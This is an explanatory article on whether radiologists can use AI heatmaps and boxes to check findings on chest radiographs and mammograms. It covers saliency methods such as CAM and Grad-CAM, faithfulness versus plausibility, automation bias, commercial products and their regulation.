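# Can radiologists use heatmaps to check what an AI finds on an image?

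## What is there to check when an AI marks an image?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, such as radiographs (X-ray pictures), mammograms (X-ray pictures of the breast) and computed tomography (CT) scans, which combine many X-ray measurements into cross-sections of the body. Several companies sell hospitals artificial intelligence (AI) software that examines the same images and reports abnormalities. Developers build this software by machine learning, which means they adjust a model on many example images until its output matches the answers supplied with them, instead of writing rules for what a tumour looks like. Many of these products also mark where on the image they found something, with a coloured overlay, an outline or a box, so that the radiologist can check the result before signing the report.

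Researchers usually test these AI systems on chest radiographs, which are cheap and quick to take. Some countries have far too few people to read them. Thai hospitals produce tens of millions a year, and the country has 1,277 radiologists, according to *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026). Chest radiographs are also hard to read because each is a flat image of the entire chest, so the ribs, blood vessels, heart and lungs overlap and can hide an abnormality or look like one.

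### An invented case

A 61-year-old man has a chest radiograph before a hip operation. The AI returns "lung nodule, 78%" and lays an orange patch over the upper part of his right lung. The radiologist sees a faint round density under the patch, about a centimetre across and close to the front end of the first rib. It could equally be a nodule or the end of the rib with a blood vessel crossing it. She has to accept or reject the AI's result. If she accepts it, the man will probably have a CT scan and perhaps months of follow-up, with his operation on hold. If she rejects it and the density was an early cancer, nobody may look at that spot again until he has symptoms.

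A lung nodule is a well-bounded, usually round spot no more than 30 mm across, and anything larger is a mass. *Pediatric pulmonary nodules* quotes this definition from the Fleischner Society, a professional body for chest imaging. The word describes only the spot's appearance. *Pulmonary nodules* lists possible causes ranging from passing inflammation and old infection to benign growths, lung cancer and cancer that has spread from elsewhere. Radiologists use the term "finding" for any abnormality that a human reader or an AI reports on an image, such as a nodule or fluid around the lung. The AI in the invented case has made a fairly modest claim, because it has reported a nodule without indicating whether it is dangerous.

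### Where the 78% comes from

The simplest model that could produce this result is a classifier, which gives each possible finding a score for the whole image. Its developers take a large stock of radiographs, each with a label such as "nodule" or "no nodule", and adjust the model until its scores agree with the labels. They don't teach it where the finding lies, largely because few of their images have locations marked. *Thoracic Disease Identification and Localization with Limited Supervision* (2017) describes one of the largest public collections of its day, in which the images carried disease labels but only a small subset had boxes drawn around the disease. From a disease label alone, a developer can infer that at least one patch of the image contains the disease, but not which one.

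An AI reports a finding when its score for that finding, *s*, is at or above a threshold, *t*, that the maker or the hospital has chosen (*s* ≥ *t*). This report is called a flag. In the invented case, the radiologist gets a flag for the score of 78 if the threshold is 50 but not if it is 80, even though the image, the model and the score are the same. A false flag is a flag that is wrong, and a missed finding is an abnormality that is present but that the AI does not flag. Lowering the threshold reduces missed findings but increases false flags, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold removes both kinds of error unless the scores perfectly separate patients with the abnormality from those without it.

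The classifier scores the whole image, so its result can be correct even when the heatmap highlights the wrong place. Suppose the man does have a nodule, but it is low in his left lung, half behind the heart, and the density under the orange patch is only a rib. The result "lung nodule" is then true of his radiograph, and an image-by-image tally would count it as correct, although a radiologist who followed the patch would be examining a rib.

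### Why a number is hard to argue with

Suppose the AI returned "lung nodule, 78%" and no patch. This means that 78 out of 100 patients with this score have a nodule only if the makers have checked the scores against whether patients actually had nodules and adjusted them to fit, which engineers call calibration. Even then, it applies only to patients who resemble the ones in that comparison. Otherwise, a higher score only means that the finding is more suspicious.

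Even a well-calibrated probability describes a group of patients. Hanhart and Zohar (2026) point out in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* that published accuracy does not entail that a system has classified a particular patient correctly. That is strictly true. A good record is still some reason to take a flag seriously, but it cannot identify which flags are wrong.

A colleague's opinion is different because the radiologist can question it. If a second radiologist calls the density a nodule, she can ask him why. He might say that its edge continues past the border of the rib, or that it was absent from a film two years ago, and she can check the edge or the old film. Physicians learn to do this. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* describes how two equally experienced physicians who disagree explain their reasoning to each other and may find each other's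 errors and blind spots, whereas an algorithm cannot justify its reasoning at all. Hanhart and Zohar grant that human expertise is opaque too, since an expert often cannot say why a nodule looks malignant. But the expert can still be "asked, argued with, and held responsible." They add that a doctor goes to a colleague when in doubt, while the algorithm gives an opinion on every case before anyone asks.

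If a radiologist thinks a nodule is unlikely and the AI gives a score of 78%, she can defer to it, overrule it, or settle on something in between, but she has nothing to inspect. Marking a location on the image is an attempt to give her something to check.

### Maps and marks

Developers can get a location from an AI in two ways. One is to take a trained classifier and compute which parts of the image influenced its score, which produces a saliency map. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, a 2021 survey, gives the standard definition, in which a method assigns each pixel an "importance" value meant to reflect its influence on the final classification. Software usually draws these values as colours.

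The other approach is to use a trained localizer, a model that learns from boxes or outlines drawn by radiologists to predict a finding's location as well as its name. It typically marks the image with a box, an outline or a symbol.

The orange patch could have come from a trained localizer or a saliency method, because "heatmap" can mean any coloured overlay on an image. The radiologist may not be able to tell which one produced it. A box from a trained localizer means "there is a nodule here", and she can check that against the image. A saliency map shows that a region raised the model's score, which is information about the model rather than the patient.

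### Four things a radiologist might want to know

Saliency maps address the question of where the AI looked. A classifier processes the whole image, so "looked" here refers to how much each part affects the score. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* says that a heat map in medical imaging can show the areas that the AI "has concentrated on" in reaching its conclusion.

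A patch of colour on a heatmap does not show what the AI responded to there. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that knowing where a network is looking does not tell the user what it is doing with that part of the image. She illustrates this with a photograph of a dog and two maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for the label "transverse flute", which look essentially the same. On the invented radiograph, an orange patch over the right upper lung would fit an AI that responded to a round density, but it would fit equally well if the AI had responded to the end of the rib, an old scar, or a sticker on the man's skin.

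Whether the AI is right depends on what is in the man's lung. The AI might have responded to the same density the radiologist sees, and for the same reason she would give, its roundness, but the density might still be rib. Even a perfect account of how the model reached its score would not show whether the AI is right.

A radiologist also needs to check whether the AI overlooked anything. The patch covers perhaps a twentieth of the picture. Suppose there is also a little air around the left lung, a sign of partial collapse, and the AI failed to flag it. The screen wouldn't show the omission, because an unmarked region looks the same whether it is normal or the AI missed something there.

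### Plausible maps and faithful maps

The patch in the invented case lies over lung, on something round, where a radiologist might expect a nodule. This makes the map plausible, but it is faithful only if it highlights what the model relied on. The distinction comes from research on explaining language-processing software. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning.

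A map can have either property without the other. If the classifier in the invented case had raised its score because of the sticker, a map highlighting the sticker would be faithful but look absurd. A map highlighting the round density would look plausible but misrepresent why the score rose. The radiologist can judge plausibility at a glance, but she cannot judge faithfulness by looking at the map. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

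Plausibility is also no sign that the finding is real. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing, whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, and a radiologist could be misled in the same way.

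The danger comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when one's own judgement should have overruled it. *Augmentation or erosion?* traces the idea to research on aviation. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, use an older definition, in which people substitute automated cues for "vigilant information seeking and processing", and they distinguish two resulting errors. In a commission error, the user follows wrong advice, as when a radiologist reports a nodule that she would have dismissed as rib. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, as when the air around the left lung goes unreported. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* warns that automation bias may also lead a clinician to reverse a correct decision after seeing the machine's output.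 According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

A radiologist can make the same mistake as an AI for reasons other than automation bias. The density by the rib is ambiguous, and the radiologist might have called it a nodule even without the AI.

### Verifying the advice

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation is useful to someone who decides with an AI's advice only to the extent that it lets them verify whether the advice is correct. They concede that this test may look self-evident. It still matters because most explanations describe how a model reached its answer, which usually doesn't let anyone check the answer itself.

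Their example is a maze. The AI's advice is that a way through exists. Without an explanation, a person must either believe the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can follow it to see whether it reaches the exit or hits a wall, which is faster than finding a path themselves.

If a person can easily and reliably check an AI's answers, even an AI that is usually wrong can help. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time alone. If the explanations let the person recognise every correct answer, she accepts those and works out the rest herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82. The pair is slightly more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Someone who always defers to the AI can't be more accurate than the AI.

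In a slightly different case, the orange patch would be nearly as easy to check as the path through the maze. Say the radiologist was in a hurry and passed over the right upper lung, and under the patch there is a crisp, round, two-centimetre nodule. Once she looks there, her training lets her recognise it, which settles at least whether there is a nodule. Something similar holds when software outlines an organ. The doctor does not need to understand the model if the output is "visually verifiable", as *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* observes, but this does not hold for a diagnosis from an opaque model.

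In the case as first told, the patch does much less. It directs her to the faint density by the first rib, but she still has to decide, as she would have without it, whether the density is a nodule or an overlap of rib and vessel. The colour may give her a reason to check, but it doesn't help her decide. An earlier radiograph would help if it showed that the density had not changed over several years, and so would a CT scan, which removes the overlap.

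If the patch falls outside the lung, on the metal letter that staff place beside the patient to mark left and right, the heatmap does reveal a possible problem. Fok and Weld give a similar example, in which an AI justifies a diagnosis of lung cancer by highlighting an artefact outside the lung, and agree that this should raise concern. But they think such help is rare, for two reasons. An AI can be wrong for a credible reason, in which case the patch lands on a plausible spot and gives no warning. An AI can also be right although its explanation is wrong, so a radiologist who dismisses the flag because the patch is implausible may miss a real nodule. To avoid that mistake, she still has to read the whole film from the beginning, which saves no time. Even the maze allows only a one-sided check, since a drawn path that hits a wall does not prove that no other path exists.

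Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree that depends partly on the person and the task. The same highlighted patch might let an experienced chest radiologist check the AI's finding in two seconds but leave a junior doctor unable to check it. They also limit their argument to single decisions. A developer who sees many heatmaps highlight the metal letter learns something valuable about the model, whether or not the maps help a radiologist with a particular patient.

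Their most contentious claim is that faithfulness is largely irrelevant for a single decision. This is hard to reconcile with the warning about the judge, but an example from Jacovi and Goldberg partly supports it. They imagine a text display that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The display would help its users make better decisions, even though the highlights would not be faithful to the model's reasoning.

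Which side is right about the orange patch seems to depend on how the radiologist uses it. If she uses it to decide where to look and then judges the density herself, it hardly matters whether the model relied on that spot. But if she leans towards "nodule" because the AI apparently picked out the same density that caught her eye, she is treating the patch as evidence of how the model reached its score. If the model didn't rely on that spot, the patch has misled her, even if the nodule is real.

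## How do commercial products show location, and what do their makers say it is for?

A radiologist cannot tell how the software produced an orange patch by looking at it, so she depends on what the company has published. Companies publish a lot about what their displays look like but less about how the software produces the colours and boxes.

### A purple overlay from a separate network

The Australian company Annalise.ai sells a chest radiograph tool that reports up to 124 findings, from lung nodules to surgical clips and badly placed tubes. According to its *Annalise Enterprise User Guide* (2024), the findings appear in a list beside the image, and when the radiologist selects one, a purple overlay covers the relevant area. If the software can tell only which side of the body the finding is on, it draws a purple arrow instead. Hospitals can also store the results with the patient's images,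 where an outline replaces the overlay.

Only 52 of the 124 findings come with a location. Annalise.ai says the software shows none where the location is "obvious to the clinician". That is reasonable for an enlarged heart or a curved spine, but some other omissions are harder to understand. The software shows an overlay for a single lung nodule but not for "multiple masses or nodules", or for gas under the diaphragm, which can be a thin dark line and a sign of a perforated bowel. For these findings, the radiologist gets a name and a score and has to search for the abnormality herself.

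The software shows uncertainty with a "confidence bar", which displays the score, the threshold for that finding and an interval around the score. If the whole interval lies above the threshold, users should take the finding as "most likely present". If the lower end falls below the threshold, the finding "may be present". Annalise.ai says the interval is the score plus or minus a fixed number, and tells users that it indicates the probability of a false positive. A fixed margin can't indicate that probability, because it is as wide for an obvious nodule as for a doubtful one, and because the probability also depends on how common the finding is among the patients.

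Readers can switch the overlay off, but it reappears when they hover over the location icon beside a finding. If the hospital has enabled feedback, they can reject a finding, add one that the AI missed, or report an "incorrect localisation". The separate button for location errors is sensible, because the AI can flag a finding correctly but put the overlay in the wrong place.

Annalise is unusual in that researchers have described how it produces its overlay. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, which tested version 2.0, lists three neural networks. The first identifies whether the image is a front or side view, the second classifies the findings, and the third segments them, predicting which parts of the image belong to each finding. Segmentation networks normally learn from outlines that people have drawn, so Annalise's overlay comes from a trained localizer.

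The score and the overlay therefore seem to come from different networks. If the overlay fits neatly round the density in the invented case, the radiologist learns that the third network also picked out something there. She can check the image for an abnormality at that spot, but the overlay is poor evidence of what raised the second network's score, which might have been the rib.

### Solid and dotted boxes

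ChestView US, the French company Gleamer's chest radiograph product for the American market, shows location by drawing boxes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared it in February 2025. According to Gleamer's description in the clearance documents (FDA, 2025), the software draws the boxes on a copy of the radiograph and leaves the original unchanged, so a radiologist can read the image without boxes.

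Each box has one of four labels: nodule, consolidation (lung where something has replaced the air), pleural space abnormality, or abnormality of the mediastinum (the central region between the lungs) and hila (the roots of the lungs). The labels are broad. For example, "pleural space abnormality" covers both fluid and air around the lung, which need different treatment, so the radiologist has to work out which one the software has marked.

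Gleamer's software draws a dotted box around a finding that passes only the lower of two confidence thresholds, and a solid box around one that passes both. Gleamer tested the software on 3,884 chest radiograph cases. At the lower threshold, it flagged 82.9% of the cases with a nodule and wrongly flagged 4.4% of those without. At the higher threshold, these rates fell to 48.2% and 0.6%.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest radiograph and 50 of them have a nodule. At these rates, the software would draw a solid nodule box for about 24 patients with a nodule (50 × 0.482) and about 6 without one (950 × 0.006). It would draw only a dotted box for about 17 with a nodule and 36 without one. A solid box would be right about four times in five and a dotted box about once in three. If nodules were rarer, both would be wrong more often, although the display would look the same.

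Gleamer uses the same scheme in BoneView, which looks for fractures, but a dotted box is less reliable there. Innolitics, which republishes FDA clearance records, lists the overall result as "FRACT", "DOUBT FRACT" or "NO FRACT", with a fourth message for images the software can't handle. Innolitics reports that BoneView's specificity at the lower threshold was 82.1%, so it wrongly marked about 18 in every 100 cases without a fracture. At the higher threshold it wrongly marked between 3 and 4 in every 100. A radiologist who has learned from ChestView how much attention to give a dotted box would therefore give BoneView's too much.

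When ChestView finds nothing, it prints "NO CHESTVIEW ROI" (region of interest) and a list of the abnormalities it looks for. This is useful because a radiologist might otherwise assume that an image without boxes is normal. Gleamer discloses little about how the software places the boxes. It describes the method as "supervised deep learning", which could mean that the model was trained with boxes but does not confirm it.

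### Heatmaps whose origin is unclear

The South Korean company Lunit sells INSIGHT CXR, whose display is closer to the orange patch in the invented case. The Swedish imaging company Sectra offers it on a marketplace for other firms' AI, where the page *Lunit INSIGHT CXR* lists the output as heatmaps, contour maps or both, with a score for the detected abnormality and a short written report. On its own product page, Lunit makes many claims for the software's accuracy but does not explain how it computes the maps.

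*AI-Based CXR First Reading*, a study from Moscow, describes version 3 of Lunit's software as a network whose final layer has ten channels, each specific to one abnormality. A channel in such a network is a coarse grid of numbers laid over the image, so Lunit could turn each grid into a heatmap for its own finding without adding a saliency method afterwards. But this doesn't establish whether Lunit trained the network on radiologists' outlines, which would make it a trained localizer, or only on labels for whole images. Without that information, a radiologist can't know whether a highlighted patch is meant to show where the abnormality is or which part of the image influenced the model's output.

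Lunit's mammography product, INSIGHT MMG, offers a colour heatmap, a single-colour map, a greyscale heatmap and a combined version, according to its FDA clearance summary (2026). It also gives each breast a score that reflects the likelihood of cancer. Lunit does not disclose in the summary how it generates the map. Unlike a single colour, a scale running from blue to red suggests degrees of suspicion within the highlighted area.

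### What American rules allow on the screen

A product's display also depends on the legal category under which its maker sells it. FDA regulations distinguish software for triage and notification, software for detection, and software for detection with diagnosis. Triage software reorders the reading queue so that radiologists see urgent images sooner. Under the regulation, which Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage* reproduces, a triage device "does not mark, highlight, or direct users' attention to a specific location" and cannot remove cases from the queue.

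The ban is logical because a company that wants to sell triage software has to show that it works as triage, for example that doctors reach urgent images sooner. The company doesn't have to show that radiologists read more accurately when they see the software's marks. Gleamer supplied that kind of evidence for its boxes. The drawback of the ban is that the radiologist gets a flag with nothing to inspect.

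Unlike triage software, detection software may identify, mark or highlight parts of an image that may reveal abnormalities. Software for detection and diagnosis also judges what the marked area is, for example by estimating how likely it is to be cancer. A product's category doesn't determine when the radiologist may look at the marks, as a few products show.

| Product | US category | What the radiologist sees | When she uses it | Source |
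|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage | Triage | The word "flag" or a blank | Before reading, to choose the order | Innolitics |
| ChestView US | Detection | Labelled boxes, solid or dotted | While reading | FDA |
| Lunit INSIGHT MMG | Detection with diagnosis | Heatmap and a score for each breast | After her first read | FDA |
| Lunit INSIGHT DBT (three-dimensional mammography) | Detection with diagnosis | Marks with a score for each lesion | While reading | Innolitics |

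A radiologist who reads the mammogram before seeing the heatmap can check the AI against her own opinion. If the AI's marks are visible from the start, she may never form an opinion independently of the AI.

As a result, the same company can show a location in one country and withhold it in another. Lunit (2025) states that the fourth version of INSIGHT CXR has the CE mark, so it can be sold in the European Union, but has no FDA clearance. Lunit says this version is meant to help detect and locate abnormalities. *Lunit, Inc*, a list of the company's FDA clearances up to April 2026, has six entries, and only INSIGHT CXR Triage is for chest radiographs. It covers only fluid around the lung and air around the lung, so an American radiologist using it would get no flag for the nodule in the invented case.

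Annalise also shows location in some uses but not in others. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a study of the European version, describes one use that gives clinicians overlays and labels, and another that assigns a priority in the background without displaying an overlay. Innolitics reports that an American version only provides notification of suspected findings, and that the company does not intend it to direct attention to any part of the image.

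The Indian company Qure.ai has products in several categories. Its qXR-PTX-PE is triage software, according to the FDA. Another, qXR-LN, marks suspected lung nodules between 6 and 30 mm across. It acts as a second reader and gives "adjunctive information only", according to AccessGUDID's *qXR-LN*, an entry in a US government database of devices. Then in January 2026 the FDA cleared qXR-Detect as detection software, according to Innolitics' *qXR-Detect*. The software highlights suspicious regions anywhere on the chest radiograph and sorts them into six groups, including lung, pleura, bone and hardware.

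### What the companies claim

The companies make modest claims in their regulatory documents. Gleamer says ChestView's boxes are meant to identify regions "for further consideration" by the doctor. Annalise.ai warns that the clinician must review the software's output alongside the original images and all other relevant information before making a decision. Harrison.ai, which now sells the Annalise tool under its own name, recommends in *Introduction to CXR* (2026) that doctors use its viewer next to the hospital's image system "to interrogate the findings listed". This is because the viewer shows a compressed copy of the radiograph, so a faint density by a rib may be harder to judge there than on the original.

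Qure.ai goes somewhat further, saying that qXR-Detect produces a second image that "facilitates the confirmation of the presence" of a suspicious region (quoted by Innolitics). It also tells users not to treat the output as their primary interpretation. The quoted phrase could mean that the doctor confirms the AI's finding or that the AI confirms the doctor's. A box helps the doctor check the AI's finding when the abnormality is plain once someone has pointed to it. If the AI is confirming the doctor's finding, its usefulness depends on how often the software is right.

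A marketing statement about qXR-Detect, carried by Imaging Technology News (2026), calls the product's boxes and labels "explainability" and says they help the radiologist understand "where and why an alert has been generated". A box does show where, but a box labelled "lung" gives no reason for the alert. The radiologist still has to look inside it for an edge, a shape or a change since the last film.

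Lunit's product page quotes a customer, the lung specialist Eun Hye Lee of Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea. She says abnormalities hidden by blood vessels and ribs are hard cases, and that the AI helps her to double-check them and "confirm my analysis with certainty". Such cases are almost identical to the invented case, in which the patch did little to help the radiologist decide. If Lee becomes more certain, it must be because the AI agrees with her. That may be a good reason if the software is accurate on such cases, but she would be trusting the AI's record without verifying its answer.

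In these statements, the makers do not claim that doctors can use the display to tell the AI's right findings from its wrong ones. To support that claim, a company would need a different experiment, in which doctors see right and wrong flags both with the location shown and with it hidden.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA requires makers of triage software to describe their algorithms, test them on suitable groups of patients and warn users about situations in which the device may fail. Gleamer met the rules for detection software by testing ChestView alone and with readers and including the results in the labelling. In the reader study, doctors read 240 cases with and without the software and did better with it. For nodules, the gain was larger among emergency physicians than among radiologists. Because the study only compared reading with and without ChestView, it cannot separate the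 effect of the boxes from the effect of being told that the image contains a nodule.

In January 2025 the FDA also issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends, but does not require, that makers explain to users the model's inputs and outputs, its performance in testing and its known limitations.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing these systems be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias. The Act's closest reference to heatmaps is Article 14's mention of available interpretation tools. A company could arguably satisfy both articles with a well-explained score and no location, or with a heatmap that no one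 has tested for faithfulness. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

The UK Royal College of Radiologists' draft *Integrating image analysis AI with radiology reporting workflows* strongly favours displays that users can switch on and off, because trainees should form their own interpretation before they see the AI's. Some products already work this way. According to Innolitics, the American company Imagen delivers the boxes from its Chest-CAD software in a form that radiologists can switch on and off in their ordinary image viewer.

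### Who has tested the locations

The best figures on whether commercial products mark the right place come from their makers. Lunit tested the current INSIGHT MMG on 2,412 mammograms from 28 American facilities. Two or three breast radiologists reviewed each mammogram, using biopsy reports when available, and marked any cancers. Lunit first measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with cancer than to one without. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the software scored 0.910.

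Lunit then repeated the measurement, counting a cancer only if the software had also put it in the right place. The result fell from 0.910 to 0.873 when the test was whether the map's highest point fell on the cancer. It fell to 0.817 when the test was intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map and the radiologists' outline divided by the total area the two cover. If Lunit calculated the result in the usual way, the drop to 0.873 means that in about 4 of every 100 comparisons the software ranked the patient with cancer higher but its map peaked somewhere else. By the overlap test, the software ranked the patient correctly but got the location wrong in about 9 of every 100. Lunit doesn't state how much overlap it required, so the overlap result is hard to interpret.

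This is a good result, and when INSIGHT MMG correctly flags a cancer, a radiologist can reasonably expect its heatmap to lie on the cancer. But the test doesn't cover false flags, which radiologists most need help rejecting, because a patient without cancer has no correct location for the heatmap to mark.

Qure.ai's figures show the same pattern. According to Innolitics, when the company tested qXR-Detect on its own, the software had an AUC of 0.915 for "other", one of its six categories, and scored 0.871 on a measure that also accounts for location. In a study of all the categories together, with 18 doctors and 301 cases, reading with the software raised the AUC from 0.847 to 0.872 and the location measure from 0.689 to 0.751. The larger gain on location would fit a tool that mainly shows doctors where to look, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

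Tests in hospitals have mostly measured whether the software names the right finding. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* compared Annalise with radiologists' reports in 1,404 injured patients who also had a CT scan within a day. The AI was better at identifying air around the lung and partial lung collapse, and the radiologists were better at identifying fractures of the collarbone, upper arm and shoulder blade. The researchers scored only whether each injury was present, so an overlay on the wrong collarbone would not have changed the results. The Moscow study of Lunit's software, in which 160 radiologists read 73 cases and rated how likely each image was to show disease, did not score location either. The European study of Annalise's triage function expressly excluded the accuracy of the overlays.

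Few independent studies have tested how accurately commercial products show location, perhaps partly because these tests take more work. A researcher can often learn from an existing report whether a patient has a fracture, but to score an overlay she needs someone to draw the correct outline on every image. Researchers have done this far more often for models they built themselves than for the software hospitals buy.

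## How is a heatmap made, and does it show what the model relied on?

If the orange patch in the invented case is a saliency map, the software computed it from a trained classifier. The simplest method uses only multiplication and addition.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small filters. Each filter responds to a pattern. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers respond to combinations of the earlier ones. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids called feature maps, one for each pattern, with high numbers where the pattern seems to be present. Nobody chooses the patterns, and many have no name. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used a common network called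 DenseNet-121, which turns a 320 × 320 pixel radiograph into 1,024 grids of 10 × 10 positions.

Write A_k(u, v) for the number in grid k at row u and column v. If each grid has H rows and W columns, it has HW positions. To get from the grids to a score for "nodule", the network averages each grid over all its positions, multiplies each average by a weight w_k, adds up the results, and adds a constant b called the bias:

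z = Σ_k w_k × (average of A_k) + b

The weight is positive if the pattern counts towards a nodule and negative if it counts against one. The last step converts the score z into a number between 0 and 1, which the software can display as a percentage.

Averaging discards location, because a high number in the corner of a grid raises the average as much as a high number in the middle. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, showed that the location is still available one step earlier. They multiplied each grid by its weight, without averaging, and added the grids together position by position:

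M(u, v) = Σ_k w_k × A_k(u, v)

To make one kind of heatmap, software enlarges a class activation map to the size of the image and colours it. Zhou and colleagues trained their networks on 1.3 million photographs that had labels but no marked locations, and the maps still highlighted relevant parts of the image, such as the toothbrush for "brushing teeth". The maps tended to cover the most distinctive part of an object, such as a hen's head, and not always the whole object.

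This method works only if the network ends by averaging and weighting. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extends it to other convolutional networks by using gradients. Each gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one number in a grid changes slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids as before, and sets any negative total to zero.

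For a network that ends by averaging and weighting, class activation mapping and Grad-CAM give the same picture. If one number in grid k rises by a small amount, the grid's average rises by 1/HW of that amount, and the score rises by w_k/HW of it. The gradient is therefore w_k/HW at every position, and so is its average. Grad-CAM uses this average as the weight for grid k, so its result is the class activation map divided by HW, with negative values set to zero. Chapagai and colleagues computed both maps for eight radiographs. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by HW, the results differed by at most 0.000015, on maps whose peak value was 31.25.

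### The map adds up to the score

The class activation map and the score use the same grids and the same weights, so they must be related. To see how, write out the average in the formula for the score and move the bias to the other side:

z − b = Σ_k w_k × (1/HW) × Σ_(u,v) A_k(u, v)

The order of addition doesn't matter, so it is possible to add over the grids first and over the positions afterwards:

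z − b = (1/HW) × Σ_(u,v) Σ_k w_k × A_k(u, v) = (1/HW) × Σ_(u,v) M(u, v)

Multiplying both sides by HW gives

Σ_(u,v) M(u, v) = HW × (z − b)

The sum of the map over all positions therefore equals the number of positions times the difference between the score and the bias. Zhou and colleagues gave a simpler formula that sums each grid instead of averaging it and sets the bias to zero, so the map adds up to the score itself.

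For example, a tiny network could have two 2 × 2 grids, weights of 1 and 0.5, and a bias of −1.

| Position | A_1 | A_2 | M = 1 × A_1 + 0.5 × A_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Upper right | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The four values in each grid add up to 4, so each average is 1. The score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 − 1 = 0.5, which the last step converts to about 62%. The formula gives 4 × (0.5 + 1) = 6, which is the sum of the map's values.

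If the 4 moves from the upper left to the lower left, the map looks different, but its sum is still 6 and the score is still 0.5. The same is true if the 6 is spread evenly, with 1.5 at every position. At this last stage, the score depends only on the total evidence, and the map divides that total among the positions.

In a network of this kind, the class score and the heatmap show the same evidence in two ways. Chapagai and colleagues call the map "a spatial rearrangement of the evidence that the class score already summarizes". A radiologist who sees "78%" and then a patch that seems to support it may feel that she has two pieces of evidence, but independent evidence would have to come from another source, such as a second radiologist or an earlier film.

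Chapagai and colleagues found that a map's location hardly separated correct flags from false ones, though in principle it could, because the formula fixes only the map's total and not its location. They plausibly suggest that a confident false flag needs strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag.

The exact relation holds only for networks that end by averaging and weighting. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to networks with further layers after the grids, where its weights only approximate what those layers do. Chapagai and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches and computes relations between them. It has no averaging step either. The relation would also hold for Lunit's chest software, which has one grid for each abnormality, if the software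 averages each grid to get its score.

### What the colours leave out

The grid is very coarse. On a chest film 40 cm wide, each cell of a 10 × 10 grid is about 4 cm across. The nodule in the invented case is about 1 cm across, so it would fill about a twentieth of its cell. The rest could easily hold the end of the first rib, part of the collarbone and several vessels. The network gives each cell one number, so the map cannot help a radiologist tell a nodule from a rib when both are in the same cell.

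Software usually hides this by blending neighbouring cells when it enlarges the grid. The result is a smooth patch with a bright centre, which suggests that the model picked out a particular point. Other networks have grids of 7 × 7 or 14 × 14, so their cells would be about 6 cm or 3 cm wide on the same film. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest that even 14 × 14 may be too coarse for thin objects, after their maps failed to highlight bicycles. The thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung could pose a similar problem. Grids from earlier layers are finer, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that they located objects less well, because those layers respond only to simple local patterns. Locating a lesion is harder still on three-dimensional scans. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged that 37 of 150 Grad-CAM maps highlighted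 the slice with the lesion and that none pointed to the lesion's core.

Each value in the final grid depends on a part of the image much larger than its cell, because each filter takes in a neighbourhood and the neighbourhoods grow over many layers. The formula for the class activation map is exact for the final grid, but laying the grid over the radiograph assumes that the evidence in a cell came from the anatomy directly under it.

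Grad-CAM also removes the evidence against a finding. Selvaraju and colleagues had good reason to drop negative values, because keeping them raised the share of photographs in which the method failed to name and locate the object from 60% to 75%. But a radiologist may want to see what counted against a nodule. In the small example, suppose the second pattern is the straight border of a rib, and its weight is −0.5 instead of 0.5. The map's values become 4, −1, 0 and −1, the sum falls to 2, and the score falls to −0.5, or about 38%. Grad-CAM would show one bright cell at the upper left, with no sign that the rib border lowered the score from what that cell alone would have given.

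The colour scale also loses information. Software commonly divides each map by its own highest value, so the strongest cell is always red. Shrinking every number in the original example's grids to a tenth changes the map's values to 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and lowers the score to −0.85, or about 30%. Dividing each map by its own maximum turns both into 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.25, so the 62% case and the 30% case have identical heatmaps.

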